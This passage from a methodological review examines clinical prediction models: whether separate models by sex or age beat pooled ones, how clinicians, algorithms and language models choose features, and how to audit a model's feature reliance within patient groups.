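The overall AUCs, 0.829 for the global model and 0.846 for the separate ones, are averages of these figures weighted by group size, so ranking one group above another does not raise either model's overall AUC. Chang and colleagues report no confidence intervals, but in women aged 40 to 60 the gain is about four times the standard error of the AUC, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

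Unequal tuning is a more plausible explanation. The researchers tried 100 combinations of settings for each separate model and kept the best, but they do not describe how they tuned the global model or whether it received sex and age as inputs. They selected 100 features for the separate models from more than 110,000 codes in the pooled data, and probably used the same features for the global model. All six separate models therefore started from a list that favours the larger groups. If 20% of the young men with sinusitis had a certain code and nobody else in the cohort did, its frequency would differ by only 0.4 percentage points between all cases and all controls.

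The separate models also found more cases but raised more false alarms. Sensitivity (the share of cases flagged) rose from 64.6% to 68.9%, and specificity (the share of healthy people not flagged) fell from 85.3% to 82.4%. Half of the people in the study had sinusitis, compared with 11% to 12% of the US population. If sensitivity and specificity were the same in the US population, the separate models would find about 5 more cases per 1,000 people and raise about 26 more false alarms.

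Other recent comparisons are less favourable or harder to interpret. In *The influence of sex in diagnostic modelling of knee osteoarthritis*, the generic model had an AUC of 0.764 in women, and the women's model had 0.767. In men, the generic model had an AUC of 0.729, and the men's model had 0.725. These differences are far smaller than the uncertainty in each AUC.

Rietz, Brønd and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing FREMML*, predicted fractures within a year among 2.4 million Danes aged 45 or over. Their model for both sexes had an overall AUC of 0.77 but performed less well in men. Women had about twice the fracture rate of men (1.3% against 0.6%), so a model that used only sex would have an AUC of about 0.60 in the whole population and 0.5 within each sex. The overall AUC therefore partly reflects this difference and cannot be compared directly with the AUC of a model for one sex. Jamalinia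 and colleagues' fatty liver study has the same limitation, because they reported their pooled model's overall AUC (0.769) but not its AUC in men and women separately.

Kerr, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Sex-specific machine learning classification models improve outcome prediction for abdominal aortic aneurysms*, compared general and sex-specific models within each sex. The models predicted which aortic aneurysms, or bulges in the body's main artery, would rupture or need repair. Across five random splits of the data, the general model's AUC averaged 0.80 in women and 0.72 in men, compared with 0.87 in women and 0.82 in men for the sex-specific models.

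However, the study had only 159 women, 36 of whom had a rupture or repair, so each test set included about seven of those 36. The published accuracies also imply that the women's model was tested on 31 women each time and the general model on 29 to 37, so the two models were not tested on the same sets of women. The general model's AUC averaged 0.86 for both sexes together, well above its AUC for either sex alone. These figures are hard to reconcile because sex barely predicts the outcome in these data.

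### Small, overlapping and unknown groups

Small groups make the results and the chosen features unstable. *Differential Diagnosis of Early-Stage Pulmonary Sarcoidosis With Normal Serum Angiotensin-Converting Enzyme Activity* describes separate models for men and women with pulmonary sarcoidosis, a disease that causes clumps of inflammatory cells in the lungs. A lasso chose seven features for women and ten for men, with three in common. The men's best model had an AUC of 0.989 in training and 0.896 in validation, with an interval of 0.746 to 1.000.

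*Hybrid intelligent systems for liver disease prediction* (2026) divides the Indian liver dataset that Straw and Wu used into six groups by age and sex, one of which has 26 patients. The abstract reports 94.2% accuracy on this dataset, but the models for the six groups were between 61% and 82% accurate. Those figures match whole numbers of correct predictions on test sets of 11 to 71 patients, which add up to 174 correct out of 236, or 73.7%. The unified model was 70.3% accurate, and predicting that every patient was ill would have been 71.4% accurate.

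Groups shrink quickly when developers combine attributes. Chang and colleagues had 291 men under 40. If they had split these men by race, a racial group making up 13% of them would have had about 38 men, too few to distinguish a correlation of 0.3 from chance. Yet a model may perform badly in narrow groups. In *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026), an algorithm searched for groups in which models of risk after a heart attack performed unusually well or badly. Most of the groups it found were defined by three or more variables, such as age, sex, blood pressure and the severity of heart failure.

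Using separate models also requires knowing each patient's group, and records often lack race or ethnicity. When the group is unknown, averaging the groups' predictions, weighted by the patient's chance of belonging to each group, is better than using only the common part of a data shared lasso. In the example, averaging gives x1 a weight of about 0.18. The common weight on x1 is zero because only group A has a nonzero weight, even though 90% of patients belong to that group. The pliable lasso can also handle variables that are available in training but not at prediction time.

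Finally, a weight fitted to one group is still an average over its members. A separate model for Black men, for example, would give HbA1c the same weight for those with and without a G6PD variant. Age bands also create a problem at their edges: under Chang and colleagues' scheme, a man's predicted risk of sinusitis could change on his 40th birthday with no change in his record, because the prediction would then come from a model trained on different people.

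## Who chooses the inputs: clinicians, algorithms and language models

Every method of fitting weights starts from a list of candidate features, which people or software must draw up. Nakayama and colleagues want domain experts involved. Clinicians know things about features that a dataset does not contain, but they have time to examine only a small share of the thousands in a health record, whereas algorithms can search all of them. Researchers have recently tried language models, which can use a feature's description much as a clinician would.

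### What clinicians know before seeing the data

A clinician can name known predictors of a disease without looking at the training data, so chance correlations in those data cannot affect the choice. *Enhanced Risk Stratification for Children and Young Adults*, a report on childhood leukaemia, considers this approach generally preferable because it best preserves the validity of later estimates and tests. Stepwise selection biases the weights and tends to choose different features in different samples. The clinician's advantage should be greatest in small groups, where noise features can easily outrank a useful one by chance, because a clinician who already knows that the useful feature matters can include it anyway.

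Clinicians also know when a value reaches the record and who will have access to it. Knowing the timing helps to keep out features that reveal the outcome because they are recorded after it has happened. *Methodological guidance on clinical prediction models in mental health research* gives the example of a model that healthcare staff would use to identify women at risk of depression around childbirth. Answers to an anxiety questionnaire are highly informative about depression, but the guidance advises against using them because staff lack ready access to them.

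Doctors may also know where a test is unreliable. A doctor who knows that G6PD deficiency lowers HbA1c can warn developers about the test, whereas an algorithm would struggle to find the problem in records that rarely mention the deficiency. *Supporting long-term condition management* (Burns, Cushing and colleagues, 2024) describes how clinicians and data scientists in Glasgow built models for patients with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), which narrows the airways. The clinicians identified biologically impossible values for the data scientists to remove. Burns and colleagues also advise asking clinicians why a test result is missing. If some areas test more often than others, a model can infer from missing results where a patient was treated.

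### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a research project compared models that predict which pneumonia patients will die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk ones at home. One model learned readable rules, one of which gave patients with asthma a lower risk of death. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) explain that the pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have withheld the care that kept these patients alive.

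Testing the models on held-out patients would not have exposed the problem, because those patients had received the same care. Suppose that 11% of pneumonia patients without asthma die, compared with 6% of those with asthma, but that 20% of those with asthma would die without intensive care. A model that predicts 6% for patients with asthma is well calibrated on the test set, and raising the prediction to 20% would make its measured performance worse. Only somebody who knows how hospitals treat asthma can tell that 20% is the right figure for deciding whom to send home.

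Neural networks were the most accurate models in the project, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The project's researchers still chose logistic regression for use with patients. It had learned the same asthma effect, but they could see the weight on asthma and change it. They could have corrected the networks for asthma too, but they had no way to find out what else the networks had learned. For example, the networks might also have learned that pregnancy lowers risk, if pregnant women received intensive treatment that lowered their death rate.

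Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, which has 46 features for 14,199 patients, 10.9% of whom died. Their model is

log-odds of death = baseline + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₄₆(x₄₆) + ten terms for pairs of features.

Small decision trees learn each feature's function as a curve, so a doctor can look at a graph of risk against age or temperature. The model's AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression.

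The new model also learned that asthma lowers risk. A reviewer can set the asthma term to zero or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Each term averages zero across the training patients, so setting one to zero does not shift the overall level of the predictions. Deleting the feature and retraining is less safe, because a correlated feature such as wheezing could take over part of the effect. Setting the term to zero only partly fixes the problem. In the example above, patients with asthma would get about the same 11% risk as everyone else. Redrawing the term could bring the prediction to 20%, but doctors would have to supply that number.

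The graphs also showed suspicious patterns that nobody had recorded in the 1990s. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain appeared to lower the risk of death, and Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care. Another graph suggested that the dataset codes every normal heart rate as zero, since about 91% of patients had a heart rate of zero and none had a rate between 40 and 120.

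Experts were less good at choosing cut-offs. For the original project, they divided age and other continuous measurements into ranges, such as 40 to 54 and 55 to 63. When Caruana and colleagues gave their model these ranges instead of the raw numbers, its AUC fell by about 0.01, which was most of its lead over logistic regression.

### Tests of expert review

Burns and colleagues describe a similar discovery in an early version of a model that predicted whether COPD patients would return to hospital within 90 days. The model gave a lower risk to patients with a long hospital stay in the past year, which the clinicians found odd. The data scientists then realised they had started the 90 days at admission instead of discharge. A patient still in hospital after 90 days could not be readmitted within the window, so the model had learned to associate long stays with lower risk.

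These are single cases that researchers chose to report, so they don't show how often review finds an error or removes something useful. *Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission prediction model* (Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues, 2022) comes closer to testing this. The study used 15,589 intensive care stays at a German university hospital. In 5.7% of them, the patient returned to intensive care or a step-down unit, or died, within three days of moving to an ordinary ward. The team used the same type of model as Caruana and colleagues and limited its size so that people could check all of it. Two senior physicians and the model's developer agreed in advance on reasons for excluding a curve, then discussed each curve and removed those they judged problematic.

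The model had 80 curves before the review and 67 features after it, and its AUC barely changed (0.681 and 0.680). The area under the precision-recall curve, which depends more on how well a model finds rare cases, fell from 0.130 to 0.119. This measure had a standard deviation of about 0.02 across different time periods, so the drop could be noise. The doctors could therefore remove effects they distrusted with little loss of accuracy. The study does not show that the model became safer or worked better elsewhere. Hegselmann and colleagues tested the reviewed model on data from Boston, but they retrained it there and had no unreviewed version for comparison.

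Reviewing every effect also becomes impractical in large models. Caruana and colleagues built a second model, for hospital readmission, with 3,956 features and 4,456 terms, so they looked only at the six largest effects for each of three patients.

### Expert lists against data-driven ones

Chakraborty, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2017), in *A Novel Data-Driven Framework for Risk Characterization and Prediction*, compared three models for predicting kidney failure over the next three months, using records of 4 million people with type 2 diabetes. One model used features that experts typically consider, such as age, weight and HbA1c. Another used features that a lasso had picked from the records, and the third used both sets.

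| Features | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| Data-driven | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| Both | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.93 |

The accuracy column is misleading. The figures are consistent only if kidney failure occurred in roughly 10% to 15% of cases, so a model that never predicted it would be 85% to 90% accurate. Sensitivity and specificity are more informative, and both rose. For every 100 patients with kidney failure, the combined model found 5 more than the expert model, and it wrongly flagged 4 fewer of every 100 without it. However, the data-driven list includes urea nitrogen, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. If the expert list had no direct measure of kidney function, it was a weak baseline, because any kidney specialist would have included one.

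The expert list in Steele, Denaxas and colleagues (2018), *Machine learning models in electronic health records can outperform conventional survival models*, was stronger. It used 27 features, including creatinine, to predict death among about 80,000 English patients with coronary artery disease. A standard regression on these features had a C-index of 0.793 (interval 0.791 to 0.794). An elastic net that could draw on 559 more features from the records, 586 in total, reached 0.801 (0.799 to 0.802). The experts had left out useful information, but the extra features put only 8 more pairs of patients in every 1,000 in the right order. Some of that gain may come from handling the data differently, since the larger model also divided measurements into bands and treated missing values as a separate category.

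Adding expert knowledge to a data-driven model may not improve it. Björneld, Hammar and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of the impact of expert knowledge*, predicted harmful effects of medicines from health records. They added risk scores from Janusmed, a Swedish decision-support system, for drugs that prolong the QT interval, a phase of the heartbeat. The scores did not improve the AUC significantly, but rearranging the data from one row per event to one row per patient did. The records already showed which medicines patients received, so the models may have learned much of what the scores contain. This was a single project, and other scores might add more.

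Experts can also check a list of features that an algorithm has shortened. *An effective multi-step feature selection framework for clinical outcome prediction* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes this approach for predicting acute kidney injury in 48,780 intensive care stays and death in hospital among 29,197 patients who went from the emergency department to intensive care. The team tested each feature separately, ranked the remaining features with boosted trees, and kept enough of them for both the AUC and the list to be stable. Finally, they checked the selected features against the medical literature, and two doctors reviewed those for kidney injury.

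| Stage | Features for kidney injury | Features for death |
|---|---|---|
| All candidates | 380 | 273 |
| After separate tests | 52 | 168 |
| After ranking | 35 | 79 |
| After medical check | 35 | 54 |

The medical check left the kidney injury list at 35 features but removed 25 from the list for death. Wang and colleagues give cough medicines as an example of a category that experts might reject, because the ingredients vary widely. The AUC for kidney injury stayed at about 0.744 throughout. For death, it was 0.800 with all candidates and 0.804 with the final 54 (p = 0.09). As in the German study, the check made the model easier to understand without measurably changing its accuracy.

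### Language models as selectors

*ReToP* (2026) summarises how researchers have used language models to choose features. An early method asked a model whether a feature was important and compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no". Later methods asked for scores or rankings, or assessed features through a dialogue with the model. Methods that show the model a few examples are still sensitive to the wording of the prompt. In *Representation learning to advance multi-institutional studies with electronic health record data* (2025), GPT-4's relevance scores for features agreed closely with experts' labels, but this agreement does not show that the features predict well.

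Ding, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Feature Selection Methods for EHR Diagnosis Codes*, tested prediction directly, using the diagnosis codes of 11.8 million patients with an opioid prescription, 1.2% of whom had opioid use disorder. Five methods each ranked the codes, and the researchers trained the same kind of transformer on each method's highest-ranked codes. The language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, picked the 100 most relevant codes based on each code's description and how many patients with and without the disorder had it. The table shows results for 500 codes.

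| How codes were ranked | AUC | Area under precision-recall curve |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on a model before training | 0.901 | 0.291 |
| Importance in boosted trees | 0.901 | 0.266 |
| Elastic net | 0.886 | 0.216 |
| How much more often patients with the disorder have the code | 0.846 | 0.191 |
| Language model | 0.844 | 0.191 |
| No selection (all 1,908 codes) | 0.911 | 0.458 |

The language model did no better than a simple comparison of frequencies. At most 27 of its top 100 codes appeared in any other method's top 100, whereas three of the data-driven methods shared 38 to 60 with one another. Ding and colleagues conclude that the language model finds clinically relevant diagnoses that the other methods overlook, and that it could suggest candidates for those methods. Low overlap is weak evidence for this, because a list of useless codes would also overlap little. They did not test whether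 adding the language model's codes to another method's list improves predictions, but they did test the 440 codes that at least three of the five methods had chosen. These scored 0.252, less than each of the best two methods scored alone with slightly more codes.

The comparison may also understate what the language model can do. The prompt asked for 100 codes, and it is unclear how the study chose the other 400. The prompt also told the model to exclude diagnoses that result from opioid use disorder or its treatment, while the descriptions of the other methods mention no such rule. These codes can raise accuracy on test patients, as the misleading asthma effect did, so a list that omits them may score worse but be better to use.

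Using all 1,908 codes gave by far the best precision-recall result, although Ding and colleagues call the gains beyond about 300 codes marginal. Some of that improvement could come from codes that reveal the disorder, but with this many patients there was little statistical reason to discard features.

Skinner, Guo and Li (2026), in *LLM Sparsity Prior for Robust Feature Selection*, tested a language model in small groups, where prior knowledge should help most. They predicted the rise in creatinine after heart surgery in five groups of 163 to 265 patients, with more than 1,000 candidate features. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 rated each feature from 1 to 5 without seeing any patient data. The ratings then set the initial probability that a feature belongs in the model:

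probability for feature j = s × wⱼ^η / (average of w^η over all features).

Here w is the rating, s is the share of features the researchers expect to matter, and η controls how much the ratings count. Suppose s is 1%, and the language model rates 50 of 1,000 features as 5 and the rest as 1. If η is 2, the highly rated features start with an 11% chance of mattering and the others with 0.5%. If η is 0, all of them start at 1%. The method estimates η from the patient data, so it can ignore ratings that conflict with the data.

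The next table gives the prediction error in each group. The first three columns show results from a statistical method called spike-and-slab, and the last shows results from a variant called the spike-and-slab lasso.

| Group | No ratings | With ratings | Language model states probabilities | Lasso variant, no ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 80 | 4.34 | 4.11 | 4.60 | 3.81 |
| Female smokers | 8.00 | 7.31 | 10.61 | 7.17 |
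| Black men | 6.83 | 6.29 | 10.21 | 6.31 |
| Liver disease | 3.66 | 3.63 | 4.93 | 3.49 |
| Weakened immune system | 17.57 | 17.17 | 18.52 | 14.30 |

The ratings reduced the error by 5% on average. When the language model stated the probabilities itself, the error rose in every group, by 5% to 49%. The statistical method mattered more than the ratings, since the lasso variant without ratings beat spike-and-slab with ratings in four of the five groups. Adding ratings to the lasso variant reduced its error by less than 1% on average.

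Poor feature ratings can cause large errors if a method relies on them too heavily. Skinner and colleagues simulated 100 patients with 1,000 features, 20 of which affected the outcome. They tested an earlier method, LLM-Lasso, which lowers the lasso penalty on highly rated features. With mediocre ratings, it kept 36% of the useless features with the top rating and none of the useful features with the lowest rating. Its error in estimating the weights was up to 1.64 times that of an ordinary lasso.

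Language models also have trouble choosing inputs for their own predictions. *Incentivizing Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning for Post-Arrival Emergency Care Prediction* (2026) reports that giving them more features from emergency patients' records did not consistently improve their predictions, mainly because they selected features poorly. They may be better at proposing features than at choosing which ones to use. In *FeatEHR-LLM* (2026), a language model wrote new features for conventional algorithms, which raised the AUC even with only 10% of the data.

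### Where experts go wrong

Experts can omit useful predictors, and they can also write group stereotypes into a score, as with the race term in the older kidney function equation. A language model trained on medical texts with such corrections could repeat them. Neither Ding and colleagues nor Skinner and colleagues checked for this.

Experts also disagree, but these studies of expert review do not measure how much. The team in Hegselmann and colleagues' study decided jointly on each curve. Wang and colleagues had only two doctors, and two others might have removed different features.

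Reviewers mainly notice effects that look wrong, which is a problem when a feature's relevance differs between groups. A doctor would find the weight on family history in the race-blind colorectal cancer model plausible, although it was wrong for both groups. The asthma effect stood out because it pointed in the wrong direction. A weight that is somewhat too large for one group and too small for another will probably pass review unless reviewers see the effect separately for each group.

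### Dividing the work

In a sensible procedure, clinicians list known predictors before anyone looks at the outcomes. They also note when each candidate feature becomes available, whether it records treatment, and which patients it is unreliable for. An algorithm then searches the remaining features, and clinicians review what the model has learned.

*Personalized treatment options for chronic diseases using precision cohort analytics* combines an algorithmic search for features with a final review, for high blood pressure, diabetes and high cholesterol. The candidate features came from treatment guidelines and health records. The researchers fitted 200 lasso-type regressions, each to a random 75% of the data, and kept only features that at least 150 of them had selected. Reviewers then removed features that made no physiological sense, duplicated others or could not be modified. Removing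 features that cannot be modified suits a tool for choosing treatments, but it would remove age from a general risk model.

Researchers have tested only parts of this division of labour. Adding data-driven features to an expert list improved predictions of kidney failure and of death from any cause in coronary patients, though the gain for death was small. Letting doctors remove features afterwards reduced accuracy only slightly. The strongest evidence for using clinical knowledge comes from the software change that Nestor and colleagues studied, where experts' grouping of raw codes before training prevented most of the random forest's fall in AUC.

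"Paramount" is therefore too strong if Nakayama and colleagues mean that expert-chosen features predict better. In both direct comparisons, a model limited to the expert list predicted less well than one that could also use other features from the records. The word is easier to defend for errors like the asthma effect, which more data from the same hospitals would not correct. But Nakayama and colleagues were writing about features whose relevance varies between patient groups, and none of these studies tested whether experts can identify those features in advance.

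## Checking what a model relies on in each group

Auditing a model by patient group can find wrong feature weights that look plausible to clinicians. The auditor measures the model's performance in each group and how much its predictions for that group depend on each feature. Refitting the model within the group shows how much weight each feature should have. Finally, the auditor removes the suspect feature, or restores one that feature selection dropped, and measures performance again.

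### Performance by group

A model that does well on average can still do badly for some patients. MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* describes an experiment by Olawale Salaudeen and colleagues, who trained thousands of models in one setting and tested them in another. The models that were best on average could be the worst for 6% to 75% of the new data. For example, chest X-ray models that performed better overall were worse on patients with an enlarged heart or central chest cavity. Salaudeen's algorithm searches for cases on which the ranking of the models reverses, but someone still has to work out what those patients have in common.

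An auditor needs each group's AUC, calibration and false negative rate, because they help identify different faults. If a model ranks a group's patients well but misses many of the cases among them, as logistic regression did for women in Straw and Wu's liver data, the baseline or threshold is more likely to be wrong than the weights. A low AUC in one group doesn't establish that the weights are wrong, because the outcome may be harder to predict there.

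An auditor can learn more about a model's weights by checking calibration at different values of one feature. Among the older patients in the blood test example, the pooled model overstates the risk of those with high results and understates the risk of those with low results, by two points per step. These errors can cancel out, leaving the average prediction for the group exactly right.

Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, say that researchers should check performance in key subgroups, especially when samples are large enough. They also advise against holding back a random part of the data as a test set. In their example, a model with four real predictors and ten noise predictors had an AUC of 0.815 when they fitted it to all 20,207 trauma patients. When they built it on small samples, its AUC ranged from 0.7 to almost 1 on the patients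 used to build it, and also varied widely on a held-back 30%.

Bootstrapping came closest to the correct figure. It refits the model on many random resamples and measures how much better each refitted model performs on its own resample than on the original data. Subtracting the average difference from the model's apparent performance corrects for overfitting. Bootstrapping uses every patient for both fitting and testing, which matters most in a small group.

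### How many outcomes a group needs

The precision of these measures depends mainly on how many patients in the group had the outcome. Suppose an auditor compares one group's false negative rate with that of a much larger reference group, whose own uncertainty is negligible. For an 80% chance of detecting a gap at the 5% significance level, the group needs about

cases = 7.85 × p × (1 − p) / gap²,

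where p is the group's false negative rate and 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)². For the AUC, A/(2 − A) − A² replaces p × (1 − p), where A is the group's AUC, as long as patients without the outcome far outnumber those with it. For calibration, the number is 7.85 divided by the squared logarithm of the ratio of observed to predicted outcomes.

| Measure | Large gap | Medium gap | Small gap |
|---|---|---|---|
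| False negative rate near 50% | 20 points: 49 cases | 10 points: 196 cases | 5 points: 785 cases |
| AUC, with 0.80 in the reference group | 0.10 lower: 38 cases | 0.05 lower: 118 cases | 0.02 lower: 607 cases |
| Outcomes compared with predictions | 50% more: 48 cases | 20% more: 236 cases | 10% more: 864 cases |

If 5% of patients have the outcome, getting 196 cases takes about 3,900 patients. If both groups are equally small, each needs roughly twice as many cases. With the 34 women who died in Straw and colleagues' heart failure data, an auditor could reliably detect only gaps of about 24 percentage points or more, and the study reports none that large.

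An auditor who checks 20 groups also has to correct for multiple tests. Dividing the significance level by 20 prevents most false alarms but almost doubles the number of cases needed.

Errors in the weight a model gives an uncommon feature are harder to detect than most gaps in performance. If 6% of a group's cases have a family history of a disease, distinguishing an odds ratio of 1.0 in that group from 1.8 in other groups takes about 400 cases. An audit of a few dozen cases could show that a model is badly miscalibrated for a group but would rarely identify the feature responsible.

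### Shuffling a feature within a group

Permutation importance is a common measure of reliance. The auditor shuffles one feature's values among the patients, leaves everything else unchanged, and records how much the model's error rises. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026) defines it as

R(predictions after shuffling) − R(original predictions),

where R is the average error. *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (2025) applies the idea to a neural network that predicts heart attacks, using recall, the share of true cases that the model finds. Shuffling a feature labelled "angina heart attack" lowered recall by 0.15, and shuffling age lowered it by 0.105. Chronic kidney disease scored 0.025 and smoking 0.015, a difference of one case in 100. In a group with 40 cases, the order of those two would mean little.

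An auditor checking one group should shuffle a feature's values only among that group's members. Otherwise, for example, older patients receive younger patients' results, and the score also reflects differences between the groups' averages.

Even then, the score combines reliance with relevance. For a linear model with independent features and squared error,

permutation importance = 2 × w × b × v,

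where w is the model's weight, b is the correct weight for the group and v is the feature's variance there. The table applies this to the blood test, assuming that results have a variance of 1 in each group and that each group's baseline is right. The last four rows are in squared points of risk.

| | Under 40 | Over 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct weight | 4 | 1 |
| Model's weight | 3 | 3 |
| Mean squared change in predictions after shuffling | 18 | 18 |
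| Permutation importance | 24 | 6 |
| Relevance (error that the correct weight saves) | 16 | 1 |
| Change in error if the weight becomes zero | +15 | −3 |

Permutation importance suggests that the model relies on the test four times as much in younger patients, although the test has the same weight in both groups. The change in predictions measures only reliance, so it is the better choice for measuring how much the model uses a feature.

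Predictions for older patients would be more accurate without the test, even though its score of 6 in this group looks like evidence that it helps them. Shuffling gives each patient somebody else's result, which reduces accuracy more than ignoring the test would.

Permutation importance does not detect over-reliance on a feature that is irrelevant in a group. In the earlier example with groups A and B, the pooled regression gives x1 a weight of 0.27 in group B, where the correct weight is zero, but the formula gives x1 a permutation importance of zero in that group.

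### Shapley values

Shapley values divide one patient's prediction among the features. Suppose a model's average prediction is 10% and its prediction for an 80-year-old woman with high lactate is 30%. Keeping her lactate but averaging over other patients' ages gives 20%, and keeping her age but averaging over other patients' lactate gives 14%.

Adding lactate first raises the prediction from 10% to 20%, and then adding age raises it to 30%. If age comes first, it adds 4 percentage points and lactate adds 16. A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders, so it is 13 points for lactate and 7 for age. The two values add up to the 20-point difference between her prediction and the average prediction.

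The average size of a feature's Shapley values in a group measures how much the model relies on it there. The calculation doesn't use the patients' outcomes, so it cannot show whether that reliance is right. In the blood test example, a patient one step above the group's average gets +3 points whether the correct figure is 4 or 1.

A feature's Shapley value also depends on which patients are used for comparison. Suppose two thirds of the cohort are under 40 and the older patients' results are two steps higher on average. A typical older patient gets +4 points for the test when compared with the whole cohort, but zero when compared with other older patients. A large Shapley value in one group may therefore reflect unusual results in that group rather than a larger weight.

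Both measures need a list of named features. A network that takes raw images as input has no such list, so tools such as G-AUDIT instead test recorded attributes, like the year a photograph was taken.

### Features that share credit

Correlated features complicate both measures. Suppose a model has two identical copies of a useful feature and gives each half the weight. Each copy then gets half the Shapley value that a single copy would get, but only a quarter of the permutation importance. An auditor could conclude that neither copy matters much, although shuffling both together would give the feature's full permutation importance.

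*Machine Learning Based Prediction of Surgical Outcomes in Chronic Rhinosinusitis* (2026) warns that correlated features can share or mask importance. Sex, race, income and insurance had modest importance in its neural network. If these four features are correlated with others in the model, their importance scores could understate how much the predictions depend on them.

Shuffling can also create combinations of values that no real patient would have. Shuffling haemoglobin alone, for example, may pair a normal value with the haematocrit of a severely anaemic patient. Such a pair would not appear in the training data, so the model's prediction for it may be arbitrary.

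*Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* points out that drawing replacement values that fit the patient's other features avoids this problem. However, if two features are nearly identical, that method scores both near zero. Treating them as one feature is the simpler remedy.

### Refitting, removing and adding

An auditor who suspects that a model gives a feature the wrong weight in some group can estimate the error by fitting one extra weight on that feature. The auditor keeps the model's prediction fixed and fits the extra weight using only the group's patients. If the features are independent, the extra weight is the correct weight minus the model's weight. In the blood test example, this is +1 for patients under 40 and −2 for patients over 70. Fitting one weight takes far fewer patients than refitting all the weights.

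The auditor can then train models on the group's data, with and without the feature, and use resampling to compare their errors. This estimates the feature's relevance in that group, though a small group may need the partial sharing methods described earlier to keep the estimate stable.

Removing a feature from the pooled model tests whether the group would be better off without it. In the blood test example, setting the test's weight to zero would help the older patients slightly and harm the younger ones badly, so a separate weight for each group is the better fix. Retraining the model after removing a feature can give a different result, as with asthma and wheezing in the pneumonia model.

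Once selection drops a feature, its importance is zero in every group, so only adding it back can show that a group needs it. In the example with groups A and B, adding x2 back to the pooled lasso for group B alone, with a weight of 0.5, would reduce that group's error from 1.03 to 0.78.

### Rankings from weak models

Many researchers trust a feature ranking only if the model is accurate. Lee, Baruzzo and colleagues (2024), in *Validity of Feature Importance in Low-Performing Machine Learning for Tabular Biomedical Data*, tested whether this is justified by deliberately making random forests less accurate. They trained the forests on fewer patients or fewer features, then compared the new rankings with those from the full data.

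Their synthetic data had 10,000 patients and 20 independent features. Removing features left the ranking of the rest largely intact, even when the AUC fell to between 0.6 and 0.7, but removing patients greatly changed the ranking, especially once the AUC fell below about 0.8. A forest trained on ten patients had an AUC of 0.68 but did not reliably separate important features from less important ones. A forest trained on all the patients but only ten features had an AUC of only 0.62 and still separated most of them clearly.

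Only two of the six real datasets, which had 198 to 1,569 patients each, showed a statistically significant difference, and these were in opposite directions. Removing correlated features mostly shifted the results towards the pattern seen in the synthetic data. The ranking from the full data is also an uncertain benchmark for the smallest dataset, which has only 198 patients.

The synthetic results still suggest that auditors should look at why a model is weak in a group before dismissing its feature ranking there. If the group has only 30 cases, a low AUC is a good reason to ignore the ranking, but with thousands of cases it may only mean that the data lack some important features.

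*Copula Based Fusion of Clinical and Genomic Machine Learning Risk Scores* (2025), a breast cancer study, computes each feature's permutation importance 25 times on held-out patients. It classifies a feature as stable only if the 2.5th percentile of the results is above zero and at least 80% of them are positive. The 80% condition is redundant because the percentile condition guarantees it. The 25 results reuse the same patients, so they vary less than results from 25 separate studies would.

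### Retraining from another random seed

A neural network starts from random weights, and training usually processes the patients in random order. Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, measured how much this randomness changes individual predictions. They retrained each model 100 times and recorded the width of the range that contained the middle 95% of each patient's predicted risks.

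The table gives the average widths, in percentage points, for simulated patients with a true risk of 40% to 50% and models trained on 500 patients.

| Model | Same patients, new random seed | New sample of patients |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, deterministic fitting | 0 | 26.0 |
| Logistic regression, random-order training | 8.3 | 24.0 |
| Network with one hidden layer | 10.7 | 38.9 |
| Network with two hidden layers | 13.7 | 49.1 |

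The models classified almost the same share of patients correctly, between 73% and 74% in the fixed-data runs, so the usual measures would not reveal the difference. For the networks, the effect of the seed in these figures is only a little over a quarter as large as that of a new sample, although Miller and Blume describe the two as comparable. The two-layer network had 33,841 weights for 500 patients and five features, making it far more flexible than such data would normally justify.

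Miller and Blume found the same pattern in real data on deaths within 30 days of a heart attack. The networks' predictions varied more than those of logistic regression, mainly among high-risk patients. Most of these patients stayed above the 7% treatment threshold whichever version of the network made the prediction, so their treatment recommendations rarely changed.

To count changed recommendations, Miller and Blume calculate, for each patient, the share of all pairs of retrained models in which one model puts the patient above the threshold and the other does not. This share is highest, at about half, when half of the models flag the patient. A group whose risks cluster near the threshold will have more changed recommendations than one whose risks are far from it, even if predictions vary equally in both.

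Feature importance can also change from one training run to the next. For a model already in use, an auditor needs the importance scores for that exact version. If the hospital plans to retrain it, the auditor should repeat the measurement on several versions. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* favours combining the models and then measuring importance, rather than averaging the scores from each model.

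### Searching for groups nobody listed

The fair-use tests of Suriyakumar and colleagues start with groups specified in advance. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* instead searches for combinations of characteristics for which predictions and outcomes disagree. For each characteristic, such as age, the algorithm sorts the patients by its value and tracks their cumulative shares of all deaths and of all predicted risk. If patients under 60 account for 30% of the predicted risk but 20% of the deaths, the gap is 10 percentage points.

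The algorithm shuffles the patients' predictions and outcomes together 500 times and compares the largest gap with the gaps that appear after shuffling. It splits the patients on the characteristic with the strongest evidence of a mismatch, then repeats the search within each part, up to five levels deep. The algorithm compares shares, so a model that overstates everybody's risk by the same factor would pass. The auditor still needs to check overall calibration.

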